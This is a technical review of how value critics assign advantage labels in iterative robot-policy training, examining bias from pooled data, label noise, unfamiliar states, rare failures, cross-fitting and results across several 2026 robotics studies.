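Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derived the general rule. Their method is the weighted regression that Amin and colleagues later compared with RECAP, and it also fits one critic to data from a series of policies. If policy $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the data and visits state $s$ with frequency $d_i(s)$, the best-fitting critic is

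$$\bar{V}(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i(s)\, V^{\pi_i}(s)}{\sum_j w_j\, d_j(s)}$$

The critic's estimate at each state weights each policy's value by that policy's share of the data there, and the shares can differ from state to state. Suppose the old policy recovered from a bunched-up sleeve half the time and the new one recovers 90% of the time. If the new policy also bunches the sleeve only a quarter as often, and both policies contributed the same number of episodes, the estimate is (4 × 50 + 1 × 90) / 5 = 58%, which is 32 points too low for the new policy. Old data has the most weight in states the new policy has learned to avoid, so the critic can continue to undervalue a bunched sleeve long after the robot has become good at fixing it.

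A uniform error of 20 points would largely cancel out of the advantage, but the error isn't uniform when the policy has improved more at one stage than at others. Suppose each policy makes 100 attempts at a task with a difficult grasp. The old policy gets past the grasp 60 times and finishes the task 50 times. The new one gets past it 95 times and finishes 90 times. Before the grasp, the pooled success rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. After it, the rate is 140 out of 155, or about 90%. A successful grasp therefore appears to add 20 points, but for the new policy it adds only 5, from 90% to about 95%. At the 80 steps per percentage point calculated earlier for the T-shirt task, this credits the grasp with 1,600 steps instead of 400. As with uneven speed, positive labels would be concentrated at the stage that has improved most.

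The critic's estimate can also be too high, because the data includes people. If an operator finishes from an awkward two-handed hold 95% of the time and the robot manages only 45%, a critic trained on equal amounts of data from each again estimates 70%, which is 25 points too high for the robot. Yang and colleagues warn that a critic of recorded behaviour may underrate a recovery that the policy has only just learned, and overrate actions that the policy can't execute reliably. The mix of human and robot data also changes quickly. In their phone assembly task, the share of frames in which a person was in control fell from 81.2% to 6.0% over the rounds.

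Refitting on accumulated data reduces the error slowly. After one old batch at 50% and $n$ equal batches at 90%, the estimate is $(50 + 90n)/(n+1)$. It reaches 80% after three new batches and 86% after nine, provided the policy stops improving. Refitting only on the newest batch removes the bias at once but leaves less data for each estimate. Peng and colleagues considered training a separate critic for each policy, but chose a pooled critic because separate ones could be highly inaccurate when each policy supplies little data. The trade-off depends on the state. If all 300 rollouts in a round pass through a state with a 90% success rate, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, far smaller than a 20-point bias. If only three rollouts pass through it, the standard error is 17 points, and discarding the old data gains little. A neural network generalizes across similar states,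 so the real trade-off will be less stark.

Detecting this error requires comparing predicted with actual returns at each stage, on current-policy rollouts that the refitted critic hasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, correlating critics' predictions with realised returns on rollouts of the current policy. Their own critic, which takes actions as input and aims to predict the current policy's returns, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.958, compared with 0.764 for a Monte Carlo critic like RECAP's. The rank correlations were much closer, at 0.928 and 0.909, so the two critics would have looked almost equally good if only ranking had been tested. The gap in Pearson correlation doesn't isolate the effect of old data, because the critics also differ in their inputs and training targets, and a high correlation doesn't establish that a critic is calibrated.

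### When good and bad actions become hard to tell apart

Every advantage estimate contains some error. Suppose the true advantages and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance, and the threshold is at the median. The label is then right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a random label.

A picture explains the 75%. Plot each action with its true advantage on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis. The points form a round cloud. A label is wrong only if the error has the opposite sign to the true advantage and is larger than it. Those points lie in two wedges of 45 degrees each, which together make up a quarter of the circle. For other ratios of the standard deviations $\sigma_A$ (true advantage) and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ (error), the chance of a correct label is

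$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\right)$$

Improvement can worsen this ratio even if the critic stays equally precise. Once a policy stops making its worst mistakes, its actions differ less in quality. If the true spread halves while the error stays the same, the share of correct labels falls from 75% to 65%. If it halves again, the share falls to 58%. This decline doesn't show up in the share of positive labels, which a percentile threshold fixes. There is some evidence that trained policies become more uniform, though it concerns their movements rather than their advantages. Kripner and Straka found that their fine-tuned chess policies varied less in their movements than either the human operator or the scripted expert whose demonstrations they learned from.

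Selecting the actions with the highest estimated advantages also selects for overestimates. An action can rank high because it was good or because the critic overestimated it, and most top-ranked actions benefit from both. If true advantages and errors have equal variances, half of any estimated advantage is error on average, so actions rated at +40 steps have a true advantage of about +20. A stricter threshold makes the overestimate larger. If the standard deviations are both 20 steps, the top 40% of actions have an average estimate of +27 and an average true advantage of +14, compared with +50 and +25 for the top 10%.

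The selected actions are still better than average, and stricter selection still works better, so this kind of noise slows improvement without reversing it. Systematic errors do more harm. If the critic overrates one way of holding a sleeve, that hold repeatedly gets a positive label, and the policy learns to use it more. The next round then contains many returns from that hold that are lower than the critic predicted, and the critic can learn from them when it is refit. Refitting also averages out some of the random error as data accumulates, but it can't restore differences between actions once the policy has lost them.

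Subtracting one prediction from another adds noise. If their errors are independent, the error of the difference is about 1.4 times as large as either, though errors 50 steps apart in the same episode probably have much in common and partly cancel. *VLA-Precision* (2026), a method that keeps training a VLA while the robot works, addresses a related problem with several critics that score actions. It warns that combining the critics' scores for each action before subtracting can make differences in scale and random variation look like real improvement. Its training algorithm therefore compares two actions within each critic first and then takes the smallest difference, so an action counts as better only if every critic scores it higher. This guards against chance overestimates but passes over some actions that really are better.

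Even a perfect critic would not remove the effect of luck, as in the earlier sleeve flick example. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes the same bias in its own advantage estimate, which is the change in value from one state to the next. Refitting a state-value critic does not remove this bias.

One way to estimate the critic's share of the noise is to train two critics on separate halves of the data and compare their labels on a third set of episodes. In the equal-variance case, they would agree on only two labels in three. Kripner and Straka's cross-fitting, in which a critic labels only episodes it never saw, already includes most of the steps needed for this test. Agreement is an optimistic measure because the two critics can share a bias and both credit the robot for the same lucky flick. Separating luck from skill requires repeated continuations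 from the same state.

### When the robot reaches unfamiliar states

A better policy gets further into the task and handles objects differently, so it reaches states that no earlier rollout contains. The critic still outputs a number for these new states, based on the earlier states they resemble.

Suppose the new policy lifts a shirt by the collar and lets it hang before laying it flat. In the old data, the most similar frames show shirts the robot was about to drop, and it succeeded from those frames 40% of the time. The new policy succeeds 90% of the time before, during and after the lift. A stale critic's prediction falls from 90% to 40% when the robot lifts the shirt, then returns to 90% when the robot lays it down. The lift therefore gets a strongly negative label and the laying down a strongly positive one, although both are ordinary parts of the same good movement. At 80 steps per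 percentage point, each error is 4,000 steps, which is larger than any reasonable threshold.

After a refit, the critic's training data includes the new movement, but perhaps too few examples of it. If three new frames with a 90% chance of success resemble twelve old ones with a 40% chance, and the network can't distinguish them, it will predict 50% for all of them. A larger network might separate them, but it could also memorise the episodes.

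Refitting the critic corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If the critic overrates an unfamiliar state, the positive labels train the policy to return there, and the failures collected in the next round correct the prediction. If it underrates the state, the negative labels train the policy to avoid it, so little new evidence is collected and the error can last. The few good returns from that state stay in the accumulated data, but later batches outnumber them.

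*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that when a policy learns from a fixed dataset, the improved policy may choose actions that are rare in the data, and the critic has to extrapolate to them. Bootstrapped targets, unlike Monte Carlo targets, can spread the resulting errors to earlier states. Yang and colleagues use a discount of 0.99 per step and chunks of 50 steps, so about 61% of an error at one state passes into the target one chunk earlier, and 37% into the target two chunks earlier. They use the lowest prediction of several critics to limit overestimates.

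Averaging the critic's error over all frames would hide a problem confined to a few unfamiliar ones. A better check is to run the old critic on the new rollouts before the refit, sort the frames by how closely they resemble its training data, and compare predictions with returns separately for the least familiar group. Disagreement between several critics can help find that group, but it isn't proof of an error. Critics can also agree and be wrong, since they may all have learned from the same misleading examples of dropped shirts.

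### When failures become rare

At a success rate of 95%, a round of 300 rollouts contains about 15 failures. RECAP's T-shirt and shorts task comes close to this. Fifteen failures in 300 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 8%. At 80 steps per percentage point, that five-point range amounts to about 400 steps, eight times the length of the window over which RECAP measures an advantage.

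The failures also have different causes. A particular mistake that ruins one rollout in 200 has a 22% chance of never occurring in 300 rollouts. Operators who step in before a rollout goes wrong make recorded failures even rarer.

A critic that learns nothing about failure predicts only how much time remains, so it rewards actions that save time. Suppose a hasty movement saves 10 steps but raises the risk of failure by half a percentage point, and each percentage point is equivalent to 80 steps. The movement's true advantage is 10 − 0.5 × 80 = −30, but a critic that doesn't detect the added risk gives it +10. The policy could then become faster and slightly less reliable in every round, and the advantage labels would still be positive. Directly comparing two versions to detect a rise in failure rate from 5% to 5.5% would take about 31,000 rollouts of each, for an 80% chance of detection at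 the usual 5% significance level.

Ordinary error figures improve as this problem gets worse. The chess critic's error of 205 steps combined an error of 106 on successes with 375 on failures. If the policy succeeded 95% of the time and those two errors stayed the same, the average over episodes would be 0.95 × 106 + 0.05 × 375 ≈ 120. The average error would fall by about 40%, even though the critic was no more accurate on either kind of episode.

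Ranking metrics such as AUC also become unreliable. If a fifth of the 300 rollouts are held out, the held-out set contains about three failures. Suppose a critic scores every success above two of those failures but ranks the third no better than chance. Its expected AUC falls from 1 to 0.83 because of one episode.

Refitting on only the newest data keeps the critic current but gives it just 15 failures to learn from. Including an earlier round with 50% success adds 150 more. The pooled failure rate is 27.5%, more than five times the current policy's rate, and most of the failures are mistakes that the current policy may no longer make. The critic can learn from the old failures what a ruined fold looks like, but not how likely the current policy is to ruin one.

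Starting the robot from deliberately difficult positions can also produce more failures. In a separate experiment, Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt flat in a way that often led the initial policy to fold it incorrectly, to test whether RECAP could remove that mistake. The same method could test a critic. If the current policy fails half the time from such a start, 300 rollouts would give about 150 failures by that policy. These can be used to test whether the critic recognises failures, but not to estimate how common failures are in normal use. That estimate generally requires many ordinary rollouts, which are much easier to collect in simulation. Kripner and Straka collected 10,000 simulated rollouts for one of their rounds, and at 95% success a set of that size would contain about 500 failures.

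## How accurate are critics on episodes they have not seen, and do their errors reach the policy?

A critic's error affects the robot's success rate only if it changes an advantage label, the policy follows that label, and the resulting movement helps or hurts the task. Most papers measure only the success rate. A few also test the critic on held-out episodes, or deliberately corrupt the labels to measure how much the policy changes.

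### The chess critic on new episodes

Kripner and Straka ran their critic experiments in a simulator of their chess arm. There, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert succeeded in 32% of its moves. They recorded 1,000 of this policy's rollouts and trained a critic to label them for the next policy. Their first critic, with 3 billion parameters, memorised its training episodes. They replaced it with a 500-million-parameter critic, trained it for a single pass over the data and monitored its error on held-out episodes.

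The smaller critic's average error was still lower on the episodes it had trained on (135 control steps) than on held-out ones (205). Even a single pass over the data leaves room for memorising, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and share the same episode outcome. If a simulated move takes about as long as a real one, around seven seconds, each episode contributes roughly 100 frames, so the critic is trained on each outcome about 100 times in one pass. *ViVa* (2026), which compares a RECAP-style critic with one built on a video generator, also trains both for a single pass.

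The held-out average of 205 steps probably understates the critic's error on the policy's own rollouts. The critic is off by 106 steps on successes and 375 on failures, so if every episode counts equally, successes must make up about 63% of the held-out set. The policy succeeds in only 32% of its rollouts. The held-out set therefore probably included demonstrations, since an equal mix of demonstrations and rollouts would contain about 66% successes. On rollouts alone, the same two errors would average about 290 steps.

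The labels can still be useful despite an error of 205 steps, because they depend on the difference between two predictions 15 steps (one second) apart, and part of the error cancels in the subtraction. However, Kripner and Straka report the error only for single predictions, not for these differences.

### Labels with and without a critic

They then trained new policies from the same base model on various combinations of demonstrations, rollouts and labels. Each policy attempted 1,000 moves after 79,000 training updates.

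| Training data and labels | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful rollouts, no labels | 32.9% |
| Demonstrations and all rollouts, critic labels | 30.0% |
| The same, cross-fitted critic labels | 31.3% |
| The same, labels from the episode's outcome | 29.8% |
| Outcome labels with guidance of strength 1.5 | 31.4% |
| Demonstrations and coached rollouts, critic labels | 34.7% |
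| Demonstrations and successful coached rollouts, no labels | 28.9% |

The policy with critic labels did no better than plain imitation of the demonstrations or the policy with outcome labels, which are the same for a whole episode: positive if it succeeded, negative if it failed. The critic's frame-by-frame credit assignment therefore added no measurable benefit over labelling whole episodes by outcome. This was still true after 165,000 updates, when the advantage-conditioned policies reached 29–32% and imitation reached 32%.

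The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but can't exclude a gain of two or three percentage points. With 1,000 trials per policy and success rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two policies is about 4 points, although testing every policy on the same moves may narrow it. Kripner and Straka also ran training only once per setting, so chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty.

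Their labels were also looser than RECAP's usual ones. They set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the advantages of all training frames, including demonstrations. This labeled 72% of frames in successful rollouts and 48% in failed ones as positive, so the policy learned to associate "positive" with nearly half of what happened in failed attempts. If both kinds of rollout last equally long, about 56% of all rollout frames were positive, compared with the 40% that RECAP generally aims for. Their version also leaves out RECAP's advantage-conditioned pre-training. With one task and these departures from the recipe, the null result is weak evidence against critics in general.

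The coached rollouts stand in for RECAP's human corrections. A program that reads the simulator's state hands control to the scripted expert if the piece starts to lean or slip, the gripper fails to catch it, or a simulation of the policy's next planned movements shows the piece falling over. Training on these rollouts with critic labels gave the highest success rate in the table, and a paired test against imitation gave p < 0.02. But on an easier set of moves, with the king centred on its square, the coached policy succeeded 46% of the time and imitation 50%. The table includes seven alternatives to plain imitation, and if none of them helped and the tests were independent, at least one would still fall below p = 0.02 about 13% of the time.

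### Does the policy follow its labels?

A null result could also mean that the policy ignores the label. To check, Kripner and Straka varied the label text given to the policy trained on outcome labels. It succeeded in 30% of trials with the positive label, 26% with no label and 24% with the negative label. The six-point gap between positive and negative is about three standard errors, so the label did change the robot's behaviour.

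The 26% success rate without a label is lower than the 29.9% from demonstrations alone. Adding the failed rollouts may have made the policy worse, and the positive label may have only undone the damage, though a four-point gap is at the edge of the noise. Stronger guidance didn't help, and at a strength of 2.5 success fell to 23%.

In *PAVE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps. Their policy learns to predict features of future camera images as well as actions, but its critic follows RECAP's pattern, with binned returns and Monte Carlo targets. It labels the top 30% of action chunks in each task positive. They ran three rounds and repeated the simulated experiments with five training seeds. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera, lighting and layout of tasks that the policy learned in their original form, success was 87.0% with the positive label, 82.9% with none and 66.8%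 with the negative one. On 20 tasks with randomised scenes from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, it was 45.2%, 41.6% and 24.7%.

Zhao and colleagues note that a gap like this doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a policy could also learn to show or suppress, on request, a harmless habit that the critic had mistaken for a fault. They therefore shuffled the labels within each task and trained the policy again. Success fell to 81.7% on LIBERO-Plus and 39.6% on RoboTwin, almost the same as the 81.6% and 39.8% achieved by imitating the same data without labels. The original labels must have contained information about which actions work.

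They also flipped some of the critic's labels at random. With the labels intact, success was 5.4 points higher on each benchmark than with unlabeled imitation. Flipping 10% of the labels removed more than half of that gain, leaving success at 83.8% and 42.4% on the two benchmarks. Flipping 20% removed nearly four fifths of it, leaving success at 82.7% and 41.1%.

The makeup of the positive examples helps explain this sensitivity. Suppose the flips affect positive and negative labels at the same rate. With 10% flipped, 27% of all chunks keep their positive label and another 7% gain one by mistake, so about a fifth of the positive examples are wrong. With 20% flipped, more than a third are wrong. The policy is run with the positive label, so it imitates the positive examples most directly.

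This label-flipping result is the most direct evidence here that labeling errors lower the success rate, but it doesn't show how much a real critic's errors would lower it. The unflipped labels already contain an unknown number of mistakes, and a critic's mistakes tend to concentrate in particular situations. Zhao and colleagues identify systematic errors in rare recovery states as a separate risk that random flips don't test.

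### Labeling only unseen episodes

Cross-fitting prevents a critic from labeling the episodes it trained on. It splits the episodes into, say, five groups, called folds, and trains five critics, each on four of the folds. Each critic then labels the fold it didn't train on. The policy can still train on every episode, and no label comes from a critic that has memorised that episode's ending.

Each episode has to stay within one fold, because adjacent frames are so similar that a critic trained on one has effectively trained on the next. Zhao and colleagues also keep derived copies of an episode in the same fold, and they take both predictions in an advantage from the same critic so that any constant offset cancels. Cross-fitting takes more computation and gives each critic less data. Each critic still averages over older policies, because the other folds contain the same mixture of policies.

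*SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combined five-fold cross-fitting with a low-pass filter. The framework, developed at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, automates the collection of corrections in simulation. A critic's predictions fluctuate from frame to frame, and calculating an advantage over 50 steps involves subtracting the prediction at one end from the prediction at the other, so the result depends on the fluctuations at both ends. Filtering the predictions before the subtraction removes the fastest changes.

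They used a second-order Butterworth filter with a cutoff of 1 Hz on predictions at 30 frames per second. The filter is zero-phase, meaning that it doesn't delay the signal. The usual way to achieve this is to run it forwards and then backwards through the episode, which is possible because labeling happens after the episode has ended. A fluctuation that repeats $f$ times per second then keeps the fraction

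$$g(f) = \frac{1}{1 + f^4}$$

of its size. A slow swing that takes two seconds keeps 94%, and a wobble that repeats three times a second keeps about 1%. If the critic's errors on successive frames were independent, this would cut their standard deviation to about a quarter. Errors on similar frames are probably similar, so the real reduction will be smaller. The filter can't correct a critic that is wrong throughout a stage of the task, and it also blurs real events, such as the sudden fall in value when a robot drops something.

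Wang and colleagues compared the refined method with standard RECAP on seven RoboTwin tasks. When a rollout failed, a scripted expert tried to complete the task from states saved during the rollout, and the researchers added its successful recoveries to the training data. Standard RECAP then succeeded in 76.50% of 1,400 held-out trials and the refined version in 79.36%, a gain of 2.86 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 5.36). The refined version did better on five tasks and worse on two, by 1 and 2 points. The interval accounts for the choice of test scenes but not for chance differences between training runs, though averaging over seven tasks should reduce those.

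HG-DAgger, which has no critic and imitates the expert's corrective actions, did better than both, reaching 82.14% in the same comparison. The refined labels closed about half of the gap between RECAP and HG-DAgger. The choice of training data mattered more than the refinement. Standard RECAP improved by 9.86 points when the framework picked the starting points for recoveries by task progress instead of at fixed intervals.

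The refinement made a larger difference on a real two-armed robot that plugs an Ethernet cable into a computer. Both versions trained on the same 200 demonstrations, 802 episodes with human interventions and 670 autonomous rollouts. Standard RECAP succeeded in 18 of 25 scenarios. The refined version succeeded in 24, including all of those 18. If neither version were better, the probability that all six scenarios where they differ would favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. This calculation applies only to these two trained policies, and training each version again could produce a different gap.

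These results are about policies, and the evidence about the critic itself is one plotted episode. In it, the standard critic's prediction rises before the gripper closes, while the cross-fitted critic's rises mainly as it closes. We would expect an early rise from a critic that had memorised the episode and its successful grasp, but one episode can't show that this happens generally. Wang and colleagues give no held-out critic error, and they tested cross-fitting and filtering only together, so the gain could come mostly from either. A recovery also begins in a state from a failed rollout. If the two recordings are in different folds, a critic may have been trained on a near copy of what it labels, and the paper doesn't mention keeping such pairs in the same fold.

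### Does a more accurate critic give a better policy?

Zhao and colleagues measured critic error and policy success for the same labeling schemes. They tested all the critics on a common set of episodes that none had trained on.

| Source of the labels | Average critic error | Calibration error | LIBERO-Plus success | RoboTwin success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, labeling its own training episodes | 0.054 | 0.039 | 84.8% | 43.4% |
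| Two-fold cross-fitting | 0.048 | 0.025 | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 0.047 | 0.024 | 84.7% | 43.3% |

To measure calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten groups of equal size and compared each group's average prediction with its average return. The chess study lacks this check. The error is expressed as a fraction of twice the longest allowed episode length. On a task with a limit of 500 steps, an error of 0.025 would be 25 steps, slightly more than the 20 steps over which they compute an advantage. Each group can contain frames from different tasks and stages, so errors in opposite directions may cancel within it.

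Two-fold cross-fitting lowered critic error and raised policy success compared with a single critic. Five-fold cross-fitting lowered critic error slightly further, but its policy did no better than the one trained with a single critic. A difference in critic accuracy therefore can't explain why the five-fold policy did worse than the two-fold policy. Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the schemes' positive labels overlap, and their result implies that the two-fold and five-fold critics agreed on about 94% of them.

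The first row is also hard to explain. Cross-fitting changes which episodes a critic labels, but it shouldn't make the critic more accurate on episodes that no critic has seen. A single critic trained on all the data should do at least as well on those episodes as critics trained on half of it. The cross-fitted critics use early stopping on separate validation episodes, which might explain the difference if the single critic had no equivalent. Computation also matters. When Zhao and colleagues halved each cross-fitted critic's training so that the total matched the single critic's, success fell to 84.1% and 42.7%, slightly below the single critic's results.

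Two-fold cross-fitting was also the system's default, and changing other defaults lowered success about as much as changing this one. For example, labeling the top 20% of chunks positive instead of the top 30% lowered LIBERO-Plus success by 2.8 points, and labeling the top 40% lowered it by 2.5 points. This could happen if the researchers had tuned the settings together, although they say they chose them on validation data. A smaller reason for caution is that what appears to be the same control has a RoboTwin average of 40.7% throughout the paper, but a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.4 depending on the table.

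Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve calibration directly with temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply the critic concentrates its probability on a few return bins. This lowered the calibration error of the two-fold critics from 0.025 to 0.019 and, judging from the reported overlap, changed about 4% of the positive labels. They report no policy trained on these labels, so the effect of temperature scaling on success is unknown.

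*SeeQ* (2026) instead measures how strongly a critic's predicted value reacts to small changes in the action chunk it takes as input. Over six held-out recordings of a robot hanging up a shirt, the median sensitivity was 0.093 for the full critic and 0.673 for a critic trained only for this task. A version without pre-training on robot data had the lowest sensitivity, 0.058, but the robot succeeded in only 8 of 24 trials when that version steered the policy. Low sensitivity can mean that a critic is stable or that it barely uses the action. The test can't distinguish these cases by itself because it doesn't compare predicted returns with actual ones.

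### The robot that stopped after one bag

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* reports a critic's error that reached the policy of a supermarket humanoid. The robot takes a bag of chips from a box on a trolley, turns its torso, puts the bag on a shelf and turns back for the next one. Before RECAP-style training, it managed up to four bags in a row without a manual reset, but afterwards it managed only one. The researchers trace this to the critic, which gave a finished placement a higher value than the poses on the way back to the trolley. The turn back therefore received low advantages, and the policy learned to avoid it.

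A critic can make this mistake while being well calibrated. Its only inputs are the camera images and the instruction. Some recordings end after one bag and others continue for up to six, so a frame of a bag that has just landed on the shelf doesn't show whether the episode is over. Suppose half of such frames are the last in their episode and the other half have 500 steps to go. The best prediction is then 250. After 25 steps (one second), the robot is turning back, which in this example happens only in the unfinished episodes, and the critic correctly predicts 475. The advantage of turning back is 250 − 475 − 25 = −250. This label is wrong because the robot wasted no time, even though both predictions match the average number of steps left for what the camera shows.

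The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers suggest giving the return movement a positive advantage or adding sub-tasks to the critic, but in practice they command the robot back to its starting pose. An ensemble probably wouldn't have exposed the error. When the researchers tried several prediction heads on one critic, the predictions barely differed (average standard deviation 0.009). Heads trained on the same images and targets can easily make the same mistake. The researchers also set aside 15% of the data for validation but don't report the critic's error on it.

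The critic may also be learning to predict returns that are higher for failures than for successes. The paper gives a penalty of 80 for failure and 1 for each control step, at 25 steps per second. If both use the same units, the failure penalty equals only 3.2 seconds of step penalties. The recorded successes lasted about 40 seconds on average and the failures about 24, so the average return from the first frame is about −1,000 for a success and −670 for a failure. A critic that predicted these returns perfectly would rate the failures higher for most of the episode, so making the critic more accurate would make the labels worse. The code may scale the penalty differently, though, since the paper describes failures as having clearly lower returns.

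## Does the critic keep up over successive rounds?

The held-out tests described so far examine a critic at one moment. To keep up, a critic must stay accurate as the robot's behavior changes from round to round. Three projects retrain both critic and policy over several rounds on real robots: π\*0.6, the supermarket humanoid and *Value as Memory* by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026). None plots the critic's error by round. They report changes in the policy's success and speed, and Yu and colleagues also tested finished robots with older critics put back in.

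### Two rounds of π\*0.6

Amin and colleagues tracked two tasks over two rounds. On T-shirts and shorts, with 300 autonomous rollouts a round, the success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. Throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour, rose by 50% over the two rounds. On cardboard boxes, with 600 autonomous and 360 corrected attempts a round, the success rate rose in both rounds. Throughput fell after the first round, then climbed well above its starting level.

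It is unclear how far above its starting level throughput ended. The November paper reports a twofold improvement after the second round, which seems to be relative to the start. In the conference version, Amin and colleagues write that throughput doubled "during the second iteration", which could mean relative to its level after the initial 20% drop. In that case, it ended at 1.6 times its starting level.

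Throughput is the success rate divided by the average time per attempt, so if success rose while throughput fell in the first round, the average attempt took longer. Amin and colleagues note that most failures on this task are timeouts. Suppose every failed attempt lasts the full 600 seconds and its return is the lowest value on the critic's scale. The average return would then be minus the average attempt time, and the first round would have made the policy worse by the reward the critic predicts. A failure penalty larger than the time limit could reverse that conclusion, because the extra successes would be worth more. The drop in throughput may also be noise, or it may come from slow human corrections, which always get a positive label. Measuring the critic's error in that round would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

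The strict T-shirt experiment, which counts a fold as a success only if the collar is centred and faces up, reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 rollouts. Both versions of the paper present this as learning without corrections, but the November appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 correction episodes for it. If the appendix is right, operators stepped in during about 40% of the episodes, and their corrections count as positive whatever the critic predicts. The result shows that the whole system can remove a specific mistake, but not that the critic identified the mistake.

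The T-shirts and shorts task is better evidence about the labels because it used no corrections. In the second round, half of the rollouts still came from the slower imitation policy, yet the new policy was faster than the first-round one. Imitating that mixture without labels would probably not have produced this speedup, so the second critic's labels likely still picked out faster stretches. Part of the gain could come from having more data. The conference version also reports that training without the autonomous rollouts gave a worse policy, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels because it removes the rollouts as well.

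The experiment's two rounds are a mild test of whether a critic keeps up with an improving policy. The imitation policy collects the data for the first round, so the first critic learns from demonstrations and that policy's rollouts. Only the second critic trains on rollouts from a policy that RECAP has already improved, and no critic trains on rollouts from the final policy. If the rounds continued with equal batches, the newest policy would supply half of the rollouts in round two, a fifth in round five and a tenth in round ten. Old returns would therefore have more and more weight in the critic's average, although this would matter less once the policy stopped changing much.

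The direct evidence about the critics is still the plots of predictions for a few episodes, and the captions don't identify which round's critic made those predictions. Showing a trend would require the same kind of plot from more than one round.

### Why both networks start again

Amin and colleagues restart both networks from the pre-trained checkpoints because they found this useful for avoiding drift over multiple rounds. They say that continuing from the previous round's networks might also work, but they don't report a comparison of the two.

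They don't specify what drifts, but repeated exposure to the same data is a likely cause. The data accumulates, so if each round makes one pass over all of it, a critic that keeps its weights will have seen the first batch five times by the end of round five. The chess critic memorised its episodes after two passes. A critic restarted for round five sees every batch once.

Restarting also makes it easier to undo a wrong label, because each round relabels the accumulated data with the newest critic. Suppose the first critic overrated one way of holding a sleeve and the second corrects this. A restarted policy would train only on the corrected label, whereas a policy that kept its weights would start with the habit it learned from the old label. With a restart, the mistake would remain only in the rollouts that the first-round policy recorded.

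But a restart doesn't make the critic current, because it still fits the returns of every policy in the pooled data.

### A second round that made the robot worse

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* follows the same practice. Its supermarket humanoid improved after one round and then got worse. The researchers tested each policy on 50 attempts to put a bag of chips on a shelf.

| Policy | Success | Average time of successful attempts |
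|---|---|---|
| Before RECAP-style training | 16 of 50 (32%) | 24.30 s |
| After round one | 21 of 50 (42%) | 22.37 s |
| After round two | 11 of 50 (22%) | 21.09 s |

The fall from 21 successes to 11 is about two standard errors, so chance could explain it, though not easily. Neither refined policy differs clearly from the original.

The researchers suspect distributional drift. They think the robot's own rollouts come to dominate the training data over the demonstrations, so the advantage labels depend increasingly on what the policy already tends to do, and the policy narrows to a subset of its behaviour with every round. They also argue that the task suits the method badly, because advantage estimates are most reliable when similar situations recur across episodes, and a humanoid that balances, steps and turns at the waist sees the same shelf from a slightly different angle each time.

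This is plausible, though "dominate" is a strong word here. The two rounds produced 56.9 minutes of autonomous rollouts, compared with 51.5 minutes of demonstrations, so rollouts made up just over half of the total. The dataset is also small, with 116 rollouts over two rounds, 75 of which failed. The π\*0.6 team collected more than twice as many in a single round of folding T-shirts.

To support their account, the researchers measure how far the robot's current state lies from the training data. By this measure, the refined policies move away from the demonstrated states but stay within the combined set of demonstrations and rollouts. However, the measure uses the robot's joint configuration, while the critic receives only camera images and the instruction. A familiar posture with an unfamiliar camera view would count as close to the training data but could still mislead the critic. The measure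 therefore describes how the policy's behaviour changed, but not whether the critic's accuracy did.

Another possible cause is a critic that gives speed too much weight relative to success. Such a critic would push the policy toward what the study found, which is that successful attempts became faster in both rounds even as success fell in the second. The study's failure penalty could produce such a critic if it is as small as it appears. Restarting the critic would not help, because every new critic would learn from the same reward. The times are weak evidence for this cause, though, because they cover only successes, and a policy that fails from difficult starting positions will have mostly quick attempts left to average.

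As a remedy, the researchers suggest keeping a fixed mixture of demonstrations and rollouts, or bringing demonstrations back periodically. This should help the policy retain a broad range of behaviour. But if the critic is trained on Monte Carlo targets, a permanent share of human data also keeps its predictions partly based on the returns that humans achieved. The two networks could instead use different mixtures, with a larger share of demonstrations for the policy and a larger share of recent rollouts for the critic.

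### A critic that the policy reads while acting

Yu and colleagues also use the critic's predictions as an input to the policy, a method they call value caching. Their robot assembles a cardboard box, folds a crumpled garment and joins six magnetic blocks into a toy bus. In each task, two moments can look alike but require different movements. For example, a garment corner that the gripper is about to grasp may look much like one that has just slipped out of it. The policy therefore receives the critic's last four predictions, which indicate whether the attempt has recently been progressing, stalling or going backwards.

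Training starts with demonstrations and a warm-up batch of 40 to 100 deployment episodes, depending on the task, and continues in rounds of 10 to 20 rollouts. Operators can correct the robot in the earlier rounds but not in the later ones. Both networks keep their weights from one round to the next. Half of the critic's training examples come from the newest rollouts, however many rounds have passed, and the other half come from demonstrations and older data.

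The system also reverses RECAP's order by having the previous round's critic label the new rollouts before it trains on them. The critic is therefore one short round out of date, but it never labels an episode it has already trained on, so it can't have memorised the ending. Cross-fitting provides the same protection but requires several critics.

The reported averages allow a rough check on whether the policy deteriorated. On box assembly, success averaged 96.25% over the eight checkpoints of the autonomous stage and 96.7% over the last three, so the first five averaged 96%. On the toy bus, success was 70% at the first of four checkpoints and averaged 77% over the other three. Training can evidently continue from the previous weights for eight rounds without a collapse. But each round was small, with 600 training updates for the box task, compared with 40,000 for the initial training on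 demonstrations. Also, two thirds of the policy's training examples came from demonstrations and earlier human corrections, so the policy might have remained stable even if the critic's labels had become worse.

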